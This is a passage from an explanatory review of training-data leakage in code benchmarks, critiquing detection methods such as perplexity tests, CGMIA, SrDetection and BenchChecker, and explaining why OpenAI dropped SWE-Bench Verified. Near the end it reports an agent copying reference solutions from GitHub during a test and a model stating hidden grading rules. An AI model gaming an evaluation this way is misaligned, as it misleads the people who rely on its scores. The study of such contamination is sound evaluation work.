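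Spiesberger and colleagues also found far more duplicates than Zhou and colleagues. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all its later training data. They used numerical representations of meaning to select candidates and a language model to judge them. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. A filter combining MinHash with a search for shared 13-word sequences caught less than 0.1% of the duplicate pairs. This filter is similar in principle to the automatic step in Zhou and colleagues' search.

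Their definition is broader, however. It includes training examples that pose a more general task or supply the main idea needed for a solution, and many of these would not count as leakage in LessLeak-Bench. The Codeforces figure is also sensitive to small errors, because the judge checked 100 candidates from each of five datasets for each problem. If it wrongly accepted 0.3% of them, about three quarters of the problems would have a match by accident. The 28% figure, which counts only the closest match, is less sensitive to such errors.

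### Why perplexity failed

Since most training data is private, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model's behaviour reveals which samples it has seen. They used perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave the token at position t a probability of p_t, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. The test relies on the idea that a model should have lower perplexity on a text it has already trained on.

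To test this idea, the team built AutoDetectLeak-Bench, a set of 1,300 samples, half of them leaked. They ranked the samples from lowest to highest perplexity and calculated the share of leaked samples in the first 100, the first 200, and so on up to 1,000. The share was usually between 40% and 50% for all three StarCoder models. A random order would give 50%, so perplexity was no better than guessing. Among samples with a perplexity above 10, leaked ones even outnumbered the others.

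One reason is that perplexity also depends on how ordinary a text is. Code that thousands of programmers have written in much the same way has low perplexity whether or not a particular copy was in the training data. An unusual program can still have high perplexity even if it appeared once among 306 million training files.

The choice of non-leaked samples probably made the test even harder. Zhou and colleagues took them from their manually labelled data, which suggests that the automatic filter had flagged these samples and the annotators had then judged them not to be leaked. The numbers roughly fit, since the filter flagged about 2,200 samples (about 2% of 109,000), and subtracting the 1,531 leaked ones leaves close to the 650 that the test set needed. If so, each "non-leaked" sample shared most of its word pairs with a file in StarCoder's corpus, and the model had already seen something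 very similar.

The two groups also contained different kinds of text. More than half of the leaked samples were Java, and a third came from BigCloneBench, while SWE-Bench and two code-review benchmarks produced most of the rejected pairs. Differences in perplexity between Java methods and GitHub issues could easily hide any effect of leakage. A fairer test would compare leaked and non-leaked samples from the same benchmark. The experiment is good evidence that a single perplexity ranking can't separate leaked from non-leaked samples in a mixed collection like this one, but weaker evidence that perplexity is unrelated to leakage.

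### Learning from a stand-in model

Zhao and colleagues combine perplexity with other signals in CGMIA, a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Outsiders don't know which items the model under investigation was trained on, so the method first learns from a shadow model, a stand-in whose training data the investigators control.

CGMIA fine-tunes the shadow model on some benchmark problems and holds back others. The shadow model then writes five programs for each problem. CGMIA records their perplexity, whether they pass the tests, and two measures of their similarity to the reference answer, along with numerical representations of the code's meaning from CodeBERT, an older code model. A classifier learns from this data to tell the problems used in training from the rest, and CGMIA then applies it to programs written by the model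 being checked.

The method worked well on leaks that the team created by fine-tuning, with an average AUC between 0.89 and 0.95 on four models. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random leaked item above a random non-leaked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably leaves stronger traces than chance exposure during pre-training.

On StarCoder-3B, the AUC was only 0.73. The team chose this model because they could first check its training data for the eight benchmarks with a tool called Data Portraits, which showed no sign of contamination. However, Zhou and colleagues had found 18 leaked samples in one of the eight, EvoCodeBench, so the check probably missed some leaks.

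The most relevant test used the 108 known APPS leaks in StarCoder-7B's training data and 108 other APPS problems chosen at random. CGMIA found 65% to 69% of the known leaks, depending on the shadow model, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the share of leaks found and do not report a false-alarm rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Between 59% and 64% of the problems CGMIA flagged were known leaks. Since the two groups were the same size, it must also have flagged about 37% to 48% of the other problems.

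This would make the method hard to use on the full benchmark. Applied to all 10,000 APPS problems, it would find 70 to 75 of the known leaks but also flag roughly 3,700 to 4,700 other problems, so only about 2% of the flagged problems would be known leaks. Some of the others may be leaks that Zhou and colleagues missed, but probably not thousands. The paper also reports Matthews correlation coefficients, which summarize a classifier's accuracy, of 0.41 to 0.47. These are too high, because the share of leaks found and the share of flags that were correct imply 0.2 to 0.3.

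CGMIA also treats a correct program as a possible sign of leakage. That is reasonable for StarCoder-7B, which solves about 1% of APPS problems on the first attempt, but a much stronger model would solve most of the problems whether or not it had seen them.

Zhao and colleagues use the name DetectLeak for the perplexity test, but Zhou and colleagues gave it to their search of the training data. The claim that CGMIA outperforms DetectLeak is therefore about the perplexity test, not the search.

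### Comparing a problem with renamed versions of itself

Simple code has low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this basic weakness of perplexity by comparing each sample with ten rewritten versions. A language model renames the functions and variables and replaces the example tests, without changing what the program does. If the original has a lower perplexity than all ten, SrDetection flags it as leaked. For models that reveal only their output, it instead gives the model the start of each version and measures how closely the continuation matches the real one.

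In one example, the original solution to a LeetCode problem about shipping packages had a perplexity of 1.71. The ten versions, which used names such as "cargo_weights" instead of "weights", had perplexities from 2.03 to 2.76. SrDetection correctly identified the sample as part of the model's training data, while six other methods missed it.

To measure SrDetection's accuracy, the team trained two models further on half of a set of APPS problems, then used SrDetection to identify which problems were in that half. After one pass through the data, it was right 75% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. After five passes, those figures rose to 91% and 84%. The accuracy of ordinary perplexity stayed at about 50%. When SrDetection used only the models' output, it was barely better than chance after one pass, at 55% and 52%.

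These figures don't measure how often SrDetection wrongly flags unseen code. Before the experiment, the team removed every problem whose original version already had the lowest perplexity, in order to exclude problems the models might have seen before. SrDetection uses the same rule to identify leaks, so the test set contained no problems that the method would have flagged at the start.

Such false alarms could be common. The original would come first among the eleven versions 9% of the time by chance. The rate may be higher because programmers tend to choose short, conventional names, which may be easier to predict than the replacements even in a program the model was not trained on.

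The team's survey of 15 public models suggests that this happens often. SrDetection flagged 58% of BigCodeBench's 1,140 programming tasks for StarCoder2-3B and more than 90% for many other models. Zhou and colleagues had found no leaked BigCodeBench samples in the original StarCoder's data. Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that their method may detect leakage that a search for overlapping text can't find.

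The dates make that explanation unlikely. BigCodeBench came out in June 2024, seven months after DeepSeek-Coder, yet SrDetection flagged 91.5% of it as leaked to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct. A few tasks may resemble older code, but the model can't have trained on a benchmark that didn't exist yet. Most of these detections must be false alarms, so the high rates for newer models aren't good evidence of leakage either.

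The results for APPS are also hard to accept as they stand. SrDetection flagged 41% of the problems for StarCoder2-3B and 84% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The SrDetection team describes this as consistent with earlier searches for overlap, but Zhou and colleagues' counts give 1.08% for StarCoder, or 10.8% if the apparent misprint is used. The models trained on different data, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

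SrDetection also misses leakage from the reworded problems that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. It tests for a preference for the benchmark's exact wording, and training on a renamed copy should not make a model prefer the original names.

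## The cleaned benchmarks and claims about coding ability

Zhou and colleagues deleted the leaked samples they found. The result, also called LessLeak-Bench, is a cleaned version of each of the 83 benchmarks. For 45 of them, the cleaned version is the same as the original because the search found nothing to remove. SWE-Bench Verified still has 447 of its 500 samples, BugsInPy has 446 of 501, BigCloneBench has 404 of 912, and QuixBugs has none.

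The paper gives no download address for the cleaned files. There seems to be no public copy elsewhere, and no later study appears to have tested a model on them. Zhao and colleagues must have had the list of leaked samples for at least APPS, because they tested their detector, CGMIA, on its 108 leaked problems. Anyone without the list would have to repeat the search and the labelling, and the LessLeak-Bench paper omits settings needed to get the same results.

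### What deleting samples does to a score

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a score of 80%. If those 400 include all 53 of the deleted problems, its score on the cleaned benchmark is 347 out of 447, or 77.6%. If they include none of the deleted problems, its score rises to 400 out of 447, or 89.5%. Working out the cleaned score therefore requires the model's result on each problem, not just its overall score.

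Cleaning lowers a model's score only if the model did better on the deleted problems than on the rest. In this example, the score can fall by at most 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of a test with 447 problems (about 3.7 points either way). A drop wouldn't prove that leakage had helped the model, because the deleted problems, like the leaked ones in APPS, may have been easier.

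### Clean for StarCoder, not for every model

A sample counts as leaked only relative to a particular set of training data. Zhou and colleagues recommend the cleaned versions for evaluating language models in general, but they searched only StarCoder's corpus, which contains code from 2015 to 2022. For models with secret training data, they suggest searching the largest open corpus available, but acknowledge that this can't guarantee a clean benchmark.

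A later study, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), found far more overlap in a larger corpus. It searched The Stack v2, which runs to September 2023, for the fixes from six bug-fixing benchmarks, three of which are also in LessLeak-Bench.

| Benchmark | Samples leaked to StarCoder (Zhou and colleagues) | Fixes present in The Stack v2 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10.6% | 78.9% |
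| BugsInPy | 11.0% | 67.0% |
| Defects4J | 0.4% | 71.8% |

Part of the gap comes from Wu and colleagues' broader criterion. They counted a fix as present if the corpus contained the corrected code, however much the rest of the file had changed. DetectLeak compared whole files, so it would miss a small fix in a long file.

The corpora also differ in coverage, which may matter more than their dates. The Stack v2 contains all 17 of the projects behind BugsInPy, whereas Zhou and colleagues had identified only six of them in StarCoder's data. Dates can't explain much of the gap for BugsInPy and Defects4J, because both came out before The Stack's collection ended, but some SWE-Bench fixes may have been too recent for the older corpus. Neither team applied its method to both corpora, so the figures don't show how much each difference contributes.

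The higher figures also reflect a weaker kind of exposure. A corrected file in a model's training data contains the right code, but it may not indicate that those lines fixed a bug, or which bug they fixed.

### Re-scoring the leaderboards

For models with secret training data, BenchChecker infers leakage in two steps. The first tests whether the model trained on a repository. BenchChecker selects snippets that recur in that repository and end in a word that is rare elsewhere, gives the model the beginning, and counts how often it supplies the exact word. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability P₀, the probability of at least k hits in n attempts is

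p = Σ C(n, i) P₀^i (1 − P₀)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n.

For Python, a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce about eight hits by chance, and 15 or more only 1.3% of the time. In practice, BenchChecker also gives more weight to words that are rarer or harder to guess.

The second step checks whether the benchmark's fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. It compares the code line by line and runs the benchmark's tests in doubtful cases, but it never queries the model.

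Wu and colleagues report that BenchChecker separates leaked from clean samples well on three open models, with an AUC of around 0.9. They write that all three were trained on The Stack v2, but StarCoder was trained on the first version. BenchChecker did about as well on StarCoder as on StarCoder2, which suggests that its accuracy depends more on the history of the repositories than on a given model's training data.

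The team then applied BenchChecker to 123 submissions to the SWE-Bench Verified leaderboard. The first step flagged every repository for every closed model, so the second step decided which problems counted as clean. For most of these problems, programmers had since removed or rewritten the fix. A model could still have trained on an older copy of the code that contained it.

| Model and release date | Score on all 500 | Score on problems labelled clean | Loss in points | Relative loss |
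|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% (17 of 132) | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% (43 of 129) | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0% | 26.4% (38 of 144) | 15.6 | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% (83 of 154) | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% (130 of 174) | 4.1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% (96 of 149) | 7.4 | 10.3% |

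Wu and colleagues conclude that the relative loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025 and that newer models generalise better. The 5% figure is for Doubao-Seed, which had the smallest loss of the six models from 2025. The other five lost between 8.7% and 14.7%. The trend is much weaker in percentage points, because the same loss in points is a smaller fraction of a higher score.

Some of the loss comes from the filter leaving a harder test, rather than from leakage. For Doubao-Seed, the filter kept 29% of the problems that take a programmer less than 15 minutes, but 60% of those that take one to four hours. If Doubao-Seed had solved the same share of problems at each difficulty level as before, it would have scored 76.3%. The harder mix therefore explains 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost and leaves 1.6 unexplained. The same calculation leaves 7.1 points unexplained for GPT-4 and 4.3 for GPT-5,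 so the scores still fall after accounting for difficulty.

The paper's headline claim, that filtering cuts most models' scores by more than 20% on medium-difficulty tasks, is much less secure. In SWE-Bench Verified, these tasks are the problems that take one to four hours, and filtering left only 21 to 25 of them for each of the ten best submissions. Doubao-Seed solved 9 of its remaining 25, compared with about 11 at its original rate. GPT-5 solved 5 of 21 instead of 7.

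The filtered scores are better evidence about progress. They rose from 12.9% for GPT-4 to 64.4% for GPT-5 and 74.7% for Doubao-Seed, so most of the improvement remains after filtering. Exposure to a fix also didn't guarantee success. The ten best submissions all failed the same 30 problems whose fixes BenchChecker had labelled as seen. In 16 of these cases, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place.

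### Base models that recite the test

Some newer models have memorised benchmarks far more thoroughly than StarCoder's leakage ratios suggest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study, tested four public base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question. They let it keep writing after its answer, where an evaluation would normally stop, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test.

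A HumanEval problem counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete description and the complete reference solution, apart from differences in capitals and spacing, and neither had appeared in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the original's misspelling of "example".

ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in this way, MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. These are lower bounds, because a model can learn from a problem without reciting it word for word.

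The cleaned HumanEval would be almost useless for testing ERNIE. Zhou and colleagues removed three problems, which leaves 161, and ERNIE can reproduce at least 155 of those from memory.

The researchers also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked problem as wrong but keeps it in the total. If f is the share of leaked problems and q the pass rate on the others, the Anti-Hack score is (1 − f)q, whereas deleting the leaked problems gives q. ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems, but only six of them had not leaked, so its Anti-Hack score is 3.7%, while deletion would give it 100%. The first score is accurate only if ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked problems without memorising them, and the second is based on too few problems to be reliable. A different test is the only way to measure the ability of a model that has memorised almost a whole benchmark.

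The adjustment lowered ERNIE's average score across 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. Anyone interpreting a public benchmark score therefore needs to check for leakage in the specific model, since a test that is nearly clean for one model can be useless for another.

Leakage can also involve the tests that grade an answer. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task. A language model identified these cases, and some of the rules may have been guessable. But a search that covers only problems and reference answers would miss leaks of this kind.

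### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-Bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives leakage as one of two reasons. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. Each of the three reproduced the gold patch (the human-written reference fix) or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers.

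The Claude Opus 4.5 example does less than OpenAI suggests to show that the model recalled the change. The gold patch deletes the lines that Claude quoted, so they were in the file before the fix, and the benchmark gives that file to the model anyway.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this for four other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts revealed each problem statement piece by piece and noted what the model added from memory. Each model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and recalled specific content from the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the affected files or functions, which it might have been able to do from general knowledge of a popular project.

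The team then disguised the repositories without changing what the code did. They reworded the problem statements, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug. In one example, the name "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite". Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On problems created after the models' release, scores stayed about the same, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make the task harder.

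Even this drop reflects more than leakage. A programmer who knows Django well finds bugs in it faster, and the disguise removes that legitimate advantage along with any memory of the benchmark. Still, the drop suggests that only part of these models' scores comes from familiarity with the code.

OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests and problem descriptions, which lower scores, whereas leakage raises them. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required function names or features that the description didn't mention.

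A model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement that the problem description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world ability. That may be fair for the latest rise, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With 82 faulty problems, a model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, so there was little room to improve even without leakage. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about the much larger gains before that.

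Most of that earlier improvement remained after BenchChecker's filtering. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also says that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

### Screening and replacement benchmarks

Some developers now screen their training data for more than one benchmark. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes removing material related to SWE-Bench Verified and using 13-token sequences to check for HumanEval problems. For each problem, the check divides the number of sequences the problem shares with a training document by the total number in the problem. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this measure doesn't fall when the document is long, so an exact copy of a problem and its solution scores 1 even inside a huge file. But like other searches for shared sequences, it can miss a reworded copy.

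When OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks from 11 repositories. OpenAI's test for memorised answers had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review backed by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers had identified 249.

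*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only the grading files, so the share of tasks repaired or discarded, about two thirds, is not the share that was unusable. When the team rewrote instructions because of a confirmed fault, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

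They also found that agents could obtain answers during the test itself. With internet access, one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these, so it had relied on copying for about a third of them. This is a useful check on the Anti-Hack score, which would have given the model no credit for any of the 351.

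The new version blocks all internet access except the connection to the model. This prevents an agent from looking up a fix, but it could still reproduce a memorised one. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. The original tasks have been public since 2025, so interpreting that score requires a separate check for memorised solutions. The score also leaves almost no room to measure further progress, even on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where the same model scores 98.0%.

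Another approach is to write new problems. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 284 tasks, written by software engineers, that involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code. The best system tested, GPT-5.4, solved 43.5%. For the test-writing and reorganisation tasks, the team compared the models' submissions with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence of memorised answers. They have since published the full set of tasks, so developers of later models would need to repeat that check.
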